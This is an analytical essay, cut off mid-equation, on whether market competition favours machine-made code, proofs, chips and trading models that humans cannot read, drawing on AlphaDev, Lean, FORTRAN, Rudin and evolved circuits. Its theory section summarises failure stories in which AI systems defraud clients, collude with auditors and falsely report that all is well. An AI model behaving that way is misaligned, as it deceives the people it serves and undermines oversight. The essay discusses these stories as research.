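# Machine-Made Code, Proofs, Chips and Trading Models: Does Competition Select Against What Humans Can Read?

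## What makes an artifact readable, and how machines came to write it

A program, a mathematical proof, a chip layout and a trading model are all artifacts, meaning finished products of design work that other people use or build on. For most of their history, people made them in forms that other people could read. Machines now make a growing share of all four, and some of what they make works well although nobody can follow it. If customers and employers reward speed and performance, and making an artifact readable sacrifices some of each, competition may eliminate the readable versions. Whether that happens, and what would be lost, is hard to discuss without separating a few ideas that everyday speech treats as one.

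*Legibility* is how easily a trained person can understand how an artifact works and why it takes the form it does, well enough to change it. A *specification* is the statement of what the artifact must do or prove. *Verification* establishes that the artifact meets its specification, and it can succeed even when nobody understands the artifact. *Auditability* is whether outsiders, such as a regulator, a customer or a court, can establish from records, tests or inspection what a system did and whether it followed the rules. An *after-the-fact explanation* is a separately produced account of an opaque artifact, and it may or may not describe how the artifact really works.

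### One sorting routine in three versions

Putting three numbers in ascending order is about the smallest job on which these ideas come apart. A programmer might write:

```
if (c < b) swap(b, c);
if (c < a) swap(a, c);
if (b < a) swap(a, b);
```

After the first line, b is no larger than c. After the second, c holds the largest of the three values, and the last line puts the other two in order. Anyone who has programmed for a month can follow this and make it sort from largest to smallest by reversing the three comparison signs.

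A processor does not run that text. A compiler, a program that translates source code into the processor's own instructions, can turn each line into four of them. For the last line they look like this:

```
mov   t, a     copy a into a spare register, t
cmp   b, a     compare b with a
cmovl a, b     if b was smaller, put b in a's place
cmovl b, t     ... and the saved a in b's place
```

Three such groups make twelve instructions, and fetching the numbers from memory and putting them back brings the total to eighteen. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, found a version with seventeen. It assembles programs one instruction at a time and learns from rewards for correct output and speed. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* that the textbook routine computes its smallest number as min(a, b, c), even though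 its first step has already guaranteed that b is no larger than c. Using min(a, b) gives the same answer, so the program needs one fewer copying instruction. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) write in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the result "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut".

*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) describes a routine with the same saving, found by systematic search. It uses eleven instructions instead of twelve, not counting memory accesses. An after-the-fact explanation of this routine can predict every output correctly and still be false. The natural summary is "three compare-and-swap steps", but the last group of instructions is not a compare-and-swap, and a programmer who edited it on that assumption would break the routine.

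Ullrich and Hack specify that the short version's output must be in ascending order and contain the same elements as the input. Without the second requirement, a routine that always returned three zeros would pass. Their argument that testing the six orderings of three different numbers covers every possible input overlooks ties. A routine can move one value when a comparison comes out "smaller" and another when it comes out "larger", but do neither when the two numbers are equal, so it could pass all six tests and still fail on a tie. With ties there are thirteen orderings, the number Neri (2023) used in his own tests in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The routine Ullrich and Hack print does handle ties correctly.

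Running thirteen tests is easy, but nobody can try every ordering of a thousand numbers, so a proof is needed. djbsort (2026), a library of fast sorting routines, comes with a toolkit that proves its compiled machine code correct for any given array length. One tool unrolls the machine code into a long list of elementary operations. Another applies rewriting rules until the list contains only operations that take the smaller or larger of two numbers. A third proves that the resulting program sorts correctly.

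The proof uses an old result called the 0-1 principle. A program made only of such min and max steps sorts every array if it sorts every array of zeros and ones. If the program put a 9 ahead of a 4, it would also put a 1 ahead of a 0 once every input of 9 or more was replaced with 1 and every smaller input with 0. So eight tests are enough to verify a program that sorts three 32-bit numbers, even though it has $2^{96}$ possible inputs. Longer arrays would still need too many tests, so the toolkit splits the program into steps that each merge two sorted lists, and verifies each step with a few tests. Four are enough for merging any three sorted numbers with any five. On a large server, the toolkit verified four implementations at every length from 0 to 1,024 in an hour and eleven minutes.

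When this process goes well, nobody reads the machine code. On 32-bit ARM processors, though, the toolkit at first failed on a correct routine for 64-bit numbers because its rewrite rules did not cover the patterns the compiler had produced. Fixing this meant studying the leftover operations and writing more rules.

The toolkit also records each success or failure in a file, and anyone can download the library and run the same checks. In this respect, people who cannot read the routine can still audit it. The file does not show which version of the routine a bank ran on a given day. The bank must keep its own records of that, however readable its source code is.

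### Four kinds of artifact and their readers

Source code has two important readers besides its author. One is the colleague who does code review, reading a change before it joins the shared program, looking for mistakes, and asking why it was written that way. The other is whoever has to repair or extend the program years later, often after the author has left. Code review is partly for that later programmer's benefit, since it spreads knowledge of the code beyond the author.

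A written proof should convince any competent mathematician, and journals send it to referees to find out whether it does. No referee or reader can check everything that a new result depends on. Mathematicians therefore tend to rely on papers by people they know or from journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, offers a different basis for trust. The author states the theorem as code and proves it largely with tactics, commands that find or assemble the routine steps. According to *Theorem Proving in Lean*, an introduction to the language, every step must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately on the axioms. The tactics produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Because the kernel only checks proof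 terms, a bug in a tactic cannot let a false theorem through, as the Lean reference manual points out. Users need not rely on a single kernel, since several independent ones exist and anyone may build another, according to *Lean*, a 2026 slide deck on the website of the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura.

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted by the Simons Foundation, points out that referees judge whether a paper is interesting as well as correct, and Lean does not assess interest. It will certify a result as trivial as 17 plus 18 equals 35. A person also has to confirm that the theorem coded in Lean is the intended one.

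A chip design takes several forms before manufacture. Engineers first write a hardware description, a program-like text that specifies what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. Logic synthesis software converts the description into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Placement software gives every gate a position on the silicon, and routing software draws the wires. The result is a layout, the geometric pattern the factory uses to make its masks. The design must then pass sign-off, a set of automated and human checks that the shapes follow the factory's rules, signals arrive in time, and the layout still matches the description. Engineers read the description closely because a mistake that reaches the factory can require new masks and cause months of delay. People also used to read layouts, back when they drew them themselves.

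An old-fashioned trading rule fits in a sentence: buy when the average price of the last 50 days rises above that of the last 200, and sell when it falls below. Portfolio managers, risk managers, compliance officers and investors could read it, ask what market behaviour it was a bet on, and judge when the bet would stop making money. In a typical modern system, a learning algorithm fits a model to past data, and the model turns hundreds of inputs into a forecast. Another program converts forecasts into positions, allowing for risk and trading costs, and an execution program splits the orders into pieces and sends them out. Automatic limits on price, size or message rate, called pre-trade controls, block a bad order before it reaches the market. People can read these limits and the code that trained the model, but the model itself may be thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and people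 can't read a reason to buy in any one of them.

### What reading is for

Readers find errors in claims about code as well as in the code itself. Mankowitz and colleagues reported that they had proved, by a brute-force search through roughly 10^32 programs, that no program shorter than seventeen instructions sorts three numbers. Neri wrote one with fourteen, which uses a loop, and one with fifteen, which uses a small lookup table. The published claim was too broad, though it probably holds within something like the subset of the processor's instructions that AlphaDev worked with. Neri also timed a plain C++ version, which compiles to eighteen instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. AlphaDev's version took between 6 and 29 percent longer in his tests. These are small benchmarks on a few machines, but they are a reason not to assume that the unreadable version must be faster.

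People also read an artifact to change it. Mankowitz and Michi describe how DeepMind's team reverse-engineered AlphaDev's raw instructions and translated them into C++ to make them more usable. The C++ versions went into a standard library that millions of people use. Once the researchers understood why AlphaDev's shortcut worked, they could also see that it applies in sorting networks of many sizes, because the structure it shortens recurs in them.

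Assigning responsibility also depends on someone being able to read the artifact. When a payroll program pays the wrong people, someone who can read it can trace the fault to a line a programmer wrote, to the compiler, or to a manager who asked for the wrong thing. If nobody can read it, the firm knows little more than that the system failed.

Verification is least able to replace human reading when the specification itself is wrong. Ullrich and Hack's specification allows equal elements to come out in any order, which is harmless for bare numbers. Suppose an exchange uses such a routine to rank customers' orders by price, where the earlier of two equal offers should go first. The routine could be proven to meet its specification and still put the later offer first. A programmer who knew how the exchange worked might catch this while reading the code, but a checker that compares the code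 with the specification can't.

### Compilers and automatic layout

Displacement, meaning a growing share of machine-made artifacts in a field, has happened before in computing, including in two earlier cases that few people regret. According to Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, programmers before 1954 wrote almost everything in machine language or in assembly language, which represents the processor's instructions almost directly. Earlier attempts at "automatic programming" had slowed computers by a factor of five or ten, and most programmers had concluded that nobody could automate efficient code. But programming by hand was expensive. A computer centre's programmers cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time, so programming and debugging made up as much as three quarters of the total cost. Backus's group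 at IBM feared that customers would reject their new language, FORTRAN, if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. They put most of their effort into the compiler, which they finished in April 1957.

The compiler's output astonished them. It rearranged calculations in ways they would not have thought of as programmers, though someone in the group could explain each surprise. In *A technological review of the FORTRAN I compiler*, Allen (1982) recalls code so good that some users thought it was wrong, because it bore no obvious relationship to the source. In Allen's example, the programmer uses one loop inside another to copy a ten-by-ten table. The hundred cells lie side by side in memory, so the compiler produces a single four-instruction loop that runs a hundred times.

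Layout was also automated, but more slowly. In the early 1970s, chip designers still worked at drafting tables and cut their patterns out of rubylith, a red masking film, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002). Yet by 1966 IBM engineers were already entering designs on graphical displays, checking them for errors and converting them automatically into mask patterns, as the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs* describes. Automation prevailed because chips came to hold so many more transistors. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) puts the growth at about fourfold per processor generation, or about a thousandfold over five generations. In the 1980s Intel and a group at Berkeley built one of the first industrial-strength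 design flows based on synthesis, and the rest of the industry followed. Hand design lasted longest where speed mattered most. *Designing High Performance CMOS Microprocessors Using Full Custom Techniques* (Grundmann, Dobberpuhl and colleagues) describes how Digital Equipment Corporation still used full-custom design for its Alpha and StrongARM processors in the 1990s.

People could tolerate all this because they still had a readable layer above the machine-written one they no longer read. Programmers stopped reading machine code but could read FORTRAN, which was clearer than the assembly language it replaced. In its 1954 report, the group suggested checking a program by working back from its FORTRAN text to the specification of the problem. Chip designers likewise kept their hardware descriptions. Neither case was *selection against legibility*, in which competitors win because they give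 up readability.

It also mattered that the translation between layers was deterministic and testable. The same source, compiler and settings should give the same output, so an engineer can reproduce a fault and confirm that a repair has removed it. Engineers can run compiled programs on problems with known answers, or run the same test with two compilers, as djbsort does with gcc and clang. Compilers have bugs, but everyone who uses a compiler is also testing it, and all its users benefit when a bug is fixed.

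Some engineers who still work directly in machine code rely on proofs instead of a readable layer. *s2n-bignum* is a collection of arithmetic routines for cryptography, written in machine code that its developers tune both by hand and with an automatic optimiser. Every function has a machine-checked proof that its mathematical result is correct. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS*, about an encryption routine in the same collection, explains that the code was too complex for manual review to guarantee that it was right, and that an error could have exposed customers' data. Proofs work well for arithmetic and encryption, where mathematics supplies an exact specification, but most software has no such specification.

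A language model that turns an English request into source code produces the layer that people used to write and read. The request leaves most decisions open and may produce a different program tomorrow, so it can't serve as the readable source for the program, as FORTRAN did for machine code. Proofs are moving in the same direction. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists among the events of September 2026 a stronger bound on the gaps between prime numbers, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model helped to establish and which comes with a Lean formalization. Lean's website describes a project called Tau Ceti, in which people set the roadmaps, AI writes and reviews the code, and the kernel checks it. A fitted trading model has no higher-level text that states the rule it follows. Compilers and layout tools offer little guidance on what happens when a machine writes the readable layer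 or when there is no such layer.

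## Theory: when competition removes legibility and when it preserves it

Because there is so little precedent, writers who expect competition to eliminate readable artifacts have argued mostly from stories and analogies. They disagree about where the pressure comes from, and some of their arguments support a weaker conclusion than that competition selects against legibility.

### How people could stop reading

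Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in 2021, in which machine-learning systems come to design factories, choose investments and audit companies. At first people can judge the designs. Later nobody can say why one robot is better than another, or how a plan trades cost against robustness, so people judge by whether products sell and investment accounts grow. Some of these results turn out to be fake. An automated adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. People respond by penalising any fraud they discover and adding sensors and auditors. This works for a while, but the new auditors are machines too. Near the end, some auditing systems report that all is well, while others, trained to be sceptical, always report a problem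 that they can't demonstrate in terms a person would follow.

Nobody in the story decides to give up legibility. People could still shut the factories and let experts study them, but a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals militarily. The story ends in catastrophe, but Christiano does not offer this as a forecast. He made alignment harder and the outcome worse than he expects, and he thinks slower progress would make the story much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. The shift from reading designs to judging them by results requires only that designs become complicated faster than people can learn to follow them, so it could happen without the catastrophe.

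Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web" that begins with software that automates management. Companies that don't use it fall behind, and the most automated ones trade mainly with each other. They switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail they relied on. In another version, the banks automate too, and governments demand more detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In a third version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Critch varies the details to show that the outcome doesn't depend on who takes which step. He compares competitive pressure to a control loop that keeps eliminating slower ways of producing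 things, so correcting one company or one AI system would not stop it.

Critch's companies fall behind because people are slow, not because their decisions are readable. A company could replace its managers with software that kept a clear record of every decision and its reason. Keeping the record would take some resources, but he doesn't estimate how much, and the argument about legibility depends on that amount.

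In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument from the economy to culture and the state. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage, perhaps even uncompetitive. They also expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to take over. In programming, this would make the loss of legibility reinforce itself, since a clearly written program is worth little to a company where nobody has learned to read programs. They argue that once AI systems create, select and pass on much of a culture, the works that spread may be the ones AI systems easily understand. They suggest that regulations could similarly come to suit machines better than citizens. Artifacts might then remain legible to machines rather than to people.

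Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in this account pushes in the same direction. People also reinterpret new technologies, organise against them and adopt them at different speeds, so a trend can branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Neither paper estimates how strong the two sides would be. Even successful resistance might not protect legibility, because a movement against job losses, for example, could leave unreadable software in place.

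People can also give up understanding without competition, because an answer is useful. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) uses the title phrase for what a society accumulates when it learns what works before it learns why. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but no one explained how it works until 1995, and few patients would have wanted to wait that long. Machine learning extends this practice to any field with enough data. Zittrain points out that without a theory it is hard to predict where an answer will fail. For example, MIT students altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole.

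The debt can also build up between systems. Zittrain's example is a used book about fly genetics that two Amazon sellers were offering for well over a million dollars in 2011. One seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so a $50 book would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Each rule fits on one line, but the prices rose because the two rules interacted, and neither seller was watching the interaction. Keeping every part readable therefore does not guarantee that anyone understands the whole. Testing is also limited, because ten interacting systems form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

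Zittrain doesn't want people to reject all unexplained answers. He is relaxed about machine-generated pizza recipes but much less so about medical predictions. He proposes a kind of public balance sheet that records where society relies on unexplained answers, with the data and algorithms held in escrow so that researchers can work on the explanations. Companies have little reason to do this work unprompted, because a company benefits from an answer as soon as it uses it, while a published explanation also helps its competitors.

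### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show how large these pressures would have to be. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any industry.

The *price of legibility* is what a firm or its customers give up, in money, speed or performance, to have a readable artifact instead of the best unreadable one. Suppose that making its products readable adds 15% of revenue to a firm's costs. A firm that makes unreadable products saves the 15% but runs a 5% chance each year of a failure that costs as much as a year's revenue. The firm bears half of that loss, and customers or the public bear the rest. Failures therefore cost the firm an average of 2.5% of revenue a year (5% of one half), so making unreadable products leaves it better off by 12.5% of revenue.

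To turn this advantage into market share, let *s* be the unreadable firms' share. Their odds are *s* divided by everyone else's share, 1 − *s*. Suppose these odds grow by a factor of 1.125 a year:

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}=\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\times 1.125^{\,t}$$

When unreadable firms have 10% of the market, their odds are 1 to 9, and at 50% the odds are even. The odds therefore have to grow ninefold, which at 12.5% a year takes ln 9 / ln 1.125, or about 19 years. Another 19 years would bring these firms to 90%. The growth rate is the least certain assumption, since customers may be slow to switch. If the odds grew half as fast, at 6.25% a year, reaching 50% would take 36 years.

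The risk is easy to miss because, after five years, 77% of the unreadable firms will have had no failure, and their accounts will show only savings. An investor who judged by results, like the people in Christiano's story, would see mostly good ones, even if each failure cost ten times as much.

Inspections could cancel the unreadable firm's advantage. If the firm faced a 25% chance of inspection each year and a fine of half a year's revenue, it would expect to lose 12.5% of its revenue a year to fines. Whether actual audit rules come close to this is an empirical question. A firm that could move to a country without inspections would avoid these fines, which is the problem in Critch's version with competing governments.

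But the fine would not necessarily make anyone better off. If firms had to pay for all the damage their failures caused, unreadable production would still be 10 points cheaper (15 minus 5), and firms would still choose it. Forcing them back to readable production would mean spending 15 points to prevent 5 points of damage, so selection against legibility is not always a social loss.

In this example, the market produces the wrong outcome only when legibility costs between 2.5% and 5% of revenue. Below 2.5%, firms keep their work readable out of self-interest. Above 5%, unreadable production is cheaper even after counting the harm to others. The range would be wider if the calculation included any other public benefits of readability, such as being able to learn from an artifact or find out who is responsible for a mistake.

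### When many firms fail at once

So far, firms have failed independently of one another. In an industry of 100 unreadable firms, about five would fail in an average year, and the other 95 could take over their customers. If all 100 depended on the same AI model or design tool, one flaw could stop them all. Each firm's yearly risk could still be 5%, with a long-run average of five failures a year, but the industry would typically go many years without a failure and then have 100 at once, with no firm left to take over the customers.

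Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* adds that such a failure can look like success. When several AI systems share a weakness, they may all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and the person supervising them takes their agreement as confirmation.

To include this in the example, suppose each failure does total damage equal to 1 + 4*s* years of the failing firm's revenue, where *s* is the unreadable firms' share of the market. The damage then rises from one year's revenue when *s* is close to 0 to five years' revenue when *s* is 1. As a percentage of the whole industry's revenue, society saves 15*s* a year on production and loses 5*s*(1 + 4*s*) to failures, for a net gain of 10*s* − 20*s*².

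| Unreadable firms' share | Year | Net gain to society (% of industry revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 9 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 19 | 0 |
| 90% | 37 | −7.2 |

Society's gain is largest when 25% of firms are unreadable, and beyond 50% it would have been better off with none. Firms still have reason to switch past both points, because switching gains a firm 12.5 points as long as its own share of the damage stays at half a year's revenue. Its losses might even shrink as more firms switch, because customers can't leave for a rival when all the suppliers fail together. Readable software can also have common flaws when every firm uses the same library, but people reading the code have some chance of finding them before they cause failures.

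### Reasons readable artifacts might survive

The most important number in the example is the 15%, and it may be far too high for many prediction problems. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data come in meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors.

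Those rules came from an algorithm that searches for the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. By setting λ, the modeller decides in advance how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model. In Rudin's experience, the shorter model is often nearly as accurate.

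Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a mathematical reason why simple models can often predict about as well as complicated ones. The statistician Leo Breiman used "Rashomon effect" to mean that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. Noise makes this more common. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models start to fit the randomness and do worse on new cases, so modellers restrict themselves to simpler ones, and a larger fraction of those perform about equally well. If a wiggly curve runs through a cloud of scattered points, and every curve within a wide enough band around it predicts about as well, then a smoother curve will fit inside the band too. So when there are many good models, at least one is likely to be simple.

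Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records, some from the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could understand the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

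The argument depends on noise, however. Rudin acknowledges that the effect may be weaker where the input settles the answer, as in image recognition, where enormous neural networks dominate. Writing a sorting routine, a proof or a chip layout seems closer to image recognition than to predicting manhole fires. Trading models are much noisier and fit the theory best, but being "about equally good" may not be enough in trading, because a fund can make money from a difference in accuracy that a hospital would ignore. Measured comparisons in trading and credit scoring are a better guide than the theory to whether such differences matter.

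The existence of a good simple model doesn't guarantee that someone will build it. Finding one can take a lot of computation and expertise. A company that charges for each prediction may also make more from a secret formula than from three rules anyone can copy, while prisoners or patients suffer the consequences of its mistakes. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

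For software, there is a different reason to doubt the 15%, which is that machines have to read code too. Choi (2026), in *Slop Is Not Necessarily The Future*, argues that simple code takes fewer tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process and providers charge for. A model can read less of a well-organized program before changing it and write less to make the change. Competition between coding tools should therefore favour simple code. Choi, who writes for Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, also notes that AI labs have an opposing incentive because they earn money for every token their customers use.

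Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested whether AI models are less likely to break code that people find easy to follow. They asked models to tidy up 5,000 Python programs from programming contests, each 60 to 120 lines long, without changing what the programs did. They then ran each program's tests to see whether the model had broken it. Medium-sized models had a 15 to 30% lower risk of breaking programs that scored well on CodeHealth, a measure of how hard code is for people to follow. For Claude Code, a stronger coding agent, the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the paper's four authors work for the company that sells CodeHealth. The stronger agent's result is more worrying for legibility, because if better models handle tangled code just as well, this reason for keeping code clear will weaken as models improve. The study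 can't settle this, since its programs were short and tangled code causes most of its problems in large systems.

Evidence from a larger system is mixed. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI used the company's coding agent, Codex, to build a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the program, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down rules for good code and had agents look for violations and fix them. They also divided the program into strict layers, preferred well-established "boring" technology, and moved decisions from chat threads into files stored with the code.

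A human newcomer would benefit from all of this, but the team organised the program for Codex first, accepted code that didn't match human taste, and made human review optional. So competition could preserve the structure that makes code readable while the people who can read it disappear, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Training can also preserve legibility, because today's models learned largely from code and proofs that people wrote and can easily produce familiar names and layouts. Lopopolo says boring technologies suit agents partly because the agents know them from training data. This protection may not last, because developers also train models on whether their programs pass tests, and tests don't measure clarity. This kind of training produced AlphaDev's puzzling shortcut. Agents also seem to spend little effort on readability for its own sake. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code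 Readability?* (2026) found that only 0.3% of their commits, or saved sets of changes, were about it. That figure counts only commits whose descriptions mention readability, so it is weak evidence of how clear the code was when the agents first wrote it.

Finally, buyers may pay for clarity. Rudin recounts an exchange between Breiman and Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac and had found that readable scorecards could match more complex models. Breiman thought this was an exception, but granted that interpretability is "a sellable item" for clients who want to know what is going on. He also reported biostatisticians' view that doctors would choose interpretability over accuracy. In the worked example, buyers would have to pay about 12.5% more for readable products to keep them competitive. A hospital might do that for a diagnostic tool, but someone who downloads a phone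 app never sees the code and so has little basis for comparing its readability.

Insurers could apply similar pressure, but a premium that covered only average losses would not cancel an unreadable firm's advantage. An insurer that covered all the damage would have to charge the firm at least 5% of revenue. The firm was already bearing half of that, so its advantage would fall only from 12.5 points to 10. To cancel the advantage, the premium would have to reach 15%, three times the average loss. An insurer might charge that much if it feared having to pay out on every policy in the same year, or if it had no way to estimate the risk of a product nobody understood. A firm will buy cover for harm to others only if the victims can make it pay, or if a customer or the law requires the cover.

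### A three-part test

To tell these possibilities apart in a given field, we need to know whether the machine-made artifact is spreading, whether it is less readable than what it replaces, and whether it wins because it is less readable.

We can answer the opening question about spread by looking at market share or actual use. Readability matters at the level where people work, and FORTRAN programmers worked with the FORTRAN text, not the machine code.

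Cause is the hardest thing to establish, because automation and unreadability often arrive together. If a company replaces its programmers with an AI system and cuts its costs by 15%, the saving may come entirely from automation. A fair test would compare the AI's code with a readable version made with the same tools and effort. If the readable version does just as well, unreadability was an avoidable by-product. If it loses much of the advantage, the company was winning partly by giving up readability. Giving it up can help because the best design is one people can't follow, because explaining and reviewing a design takes time, or because secrecy keeps customers from finding a cheaper alternative.

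AlphaDev's short sorting routine spread, and its raw instructions were harder to follow than the textbook version's. But it did not need to be unreadable to succeed, since DeepMind's team could explain the shortcut and release it in C++.

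## Engineering comparisons: machine-designed chips against human designs

Chips suit this test well because engineers can measure a circuit's area, speed and power use against those of a human design. The most extreme case, also one of the earliest, is a circuit that relied on effects no designer would have planned.

### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip with small logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid. It had no clock, which would have made the task trivial by letting it count ticks, so it had to time waves lasting up to a millisecond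 with cells that respond in a few nanoseconds.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the 100 cells. The algorithm started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the chip, played it five bursts of each tone and scored it on the difference in average output voltage between the tones. It kept the best string and bred 49 new ones, mostly from the better scorers, by splicing pairs together and flipping a few bits. None of the first 50 could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

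Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them badly damaged performance, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson thought such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

The circuit depended on the conditions in which it evolved, though less than its reputation suggests. When Thompson moved it to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour. The circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker when a light bulb beside the chip heated it to 43°C and when open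 laboratory windows on a cool evening cooled it to 23.5°C. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures.

He also explained why evolution might beat people. Human designers split a system into parts, restrict how the parts can interact, and repeat this at higher levels, because otherwise they couldn't predict what the system would do. Evolution doesn't need those restrictions, so it can use everything the silicon does. If he is right, some performance is available only to designers who give up legibility. But he had no human circuit to compare with the evolved one. He thought a person would need much more silicon for the same job, and admitted that a "genius" might prove him wrong.

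In 2006, NASA's three small Space Technology 5 satellites carried antennas that looked like bent paper clips. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen the bends by simulating how each shape would radiate. When the planned orbit changed, the engineers altered the target, ran the search again and had a new antenna in about a month. People normally need to understand a design to change it, but here the engineers could replace it instead. That works as long as somebody still has the search program and can state exactly what the new version must do.

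### Radio chips made of pixels

At the frequencies that phones and car radars use, a strip of metal on a chip carries current, but it also stores energy, reflects signals and affects the metal next to it. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads a Princeton group that designs such chips, told Electronics For You that engineers regard the work as a "dark art" because small changes in layout can have dramatic effects. Engineers usually start with a familiar template, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, writes that the process takes years of training and months of work.

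Sengupta's group starts with the behaviour it wants and searches for a shape that produces it, an approach called inverse design. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, by Karahan, Liu and colleagues (December 2024), describes a four-step method that uses a neural network to make the search fast.

1. The designers divide a patch of the chip into a grid of squares, each of which is either metal or bare. Even a 16-by-16 grid allows 2^256 patterns, or about 10^77.
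2. They simulate many random patterns and train the network to predict how a new one would behave. A full electromagnetic simulation is slow, and the network replaces it with a quick estimate.
3. An evolutionary algorithm proposes patterns, the network scores them, and the best ones produce the next generation.
4. The engineers simulate the winner properly, combine it with transistors, have a factory make the chip, and measure it.

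The network predicts *scattering parameters*, which describe what happens to a wave when it arrives at one of the structure's connections, or ports:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\text{wave leaving port } i}{\text{wave entering port } j}$$

A structure that passes a signal from port 1 to port 2 with little loss has an S₂₁ with a magnitude close to 1 and an S₁₁, the reflection, close to 0. The designer specifies these numbers over a range of frequencies. People can still understand the specification and the laws of physics that connect it to the metal pattern, but nobody has a short explanation of why this particular pattern meets the specification.

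Karahan and colleagues report that the method produces designs in minutes, and they demonstrate it on passive structures and complete broadband circuits. When Princeton announced the work, Sengupta said that humans "cannot really understand" the shapes, but that these designs can work better. According to Electronics For You, he also warned that the AI produces flawed configurations as well as efficient ones, so people still have to check them. Some flaws should be expected because the network's estimates contain errors, and a search through millions of patterns will tend to pick ones whose performance the network overestimates.

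Sengupta described the programme's progress in a 2026 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, "AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn't Even Imagine". According to Toohey's summary, *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (2026), the group now trains an AI to explore possible circuits much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. A diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, then draws a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. One amplifier's layout "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". According to the designers themselves, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

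The approach also works outside Princeton. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner*, a 2026 preprint from a group at Chalmers University in Sweden, describes two fabricated amplifiers that the group designed with a neural network and an evolutionary search. According to a talk abstract for IEEE IMS, a microwave engineering conference, there is "no reason to believe" that starting from templates is optimal.

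### Adders with no pattern

Digital circuits are easier to check than radio circuits because every signal is meant to be a 0 or a 1. Nvidia's PrefixRL system designs adders, digital circuits that sum two binary numbers.

The hard part of addition is the carry. At each position, the two digits may create a carry, pass on one that arrives from the right, or stop it. Two neighbouring positions can be combined into a block that does one of the same three things. Write x₀ for what the rightmost position does, x₁ for the next, and ∘ for the combining step. The carry out of four positions is then

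$$x_3\circ(x_2\circ(x_1\circ x_0))=(x_3\circ x_2)\circ(x_1\circ x_0)$$

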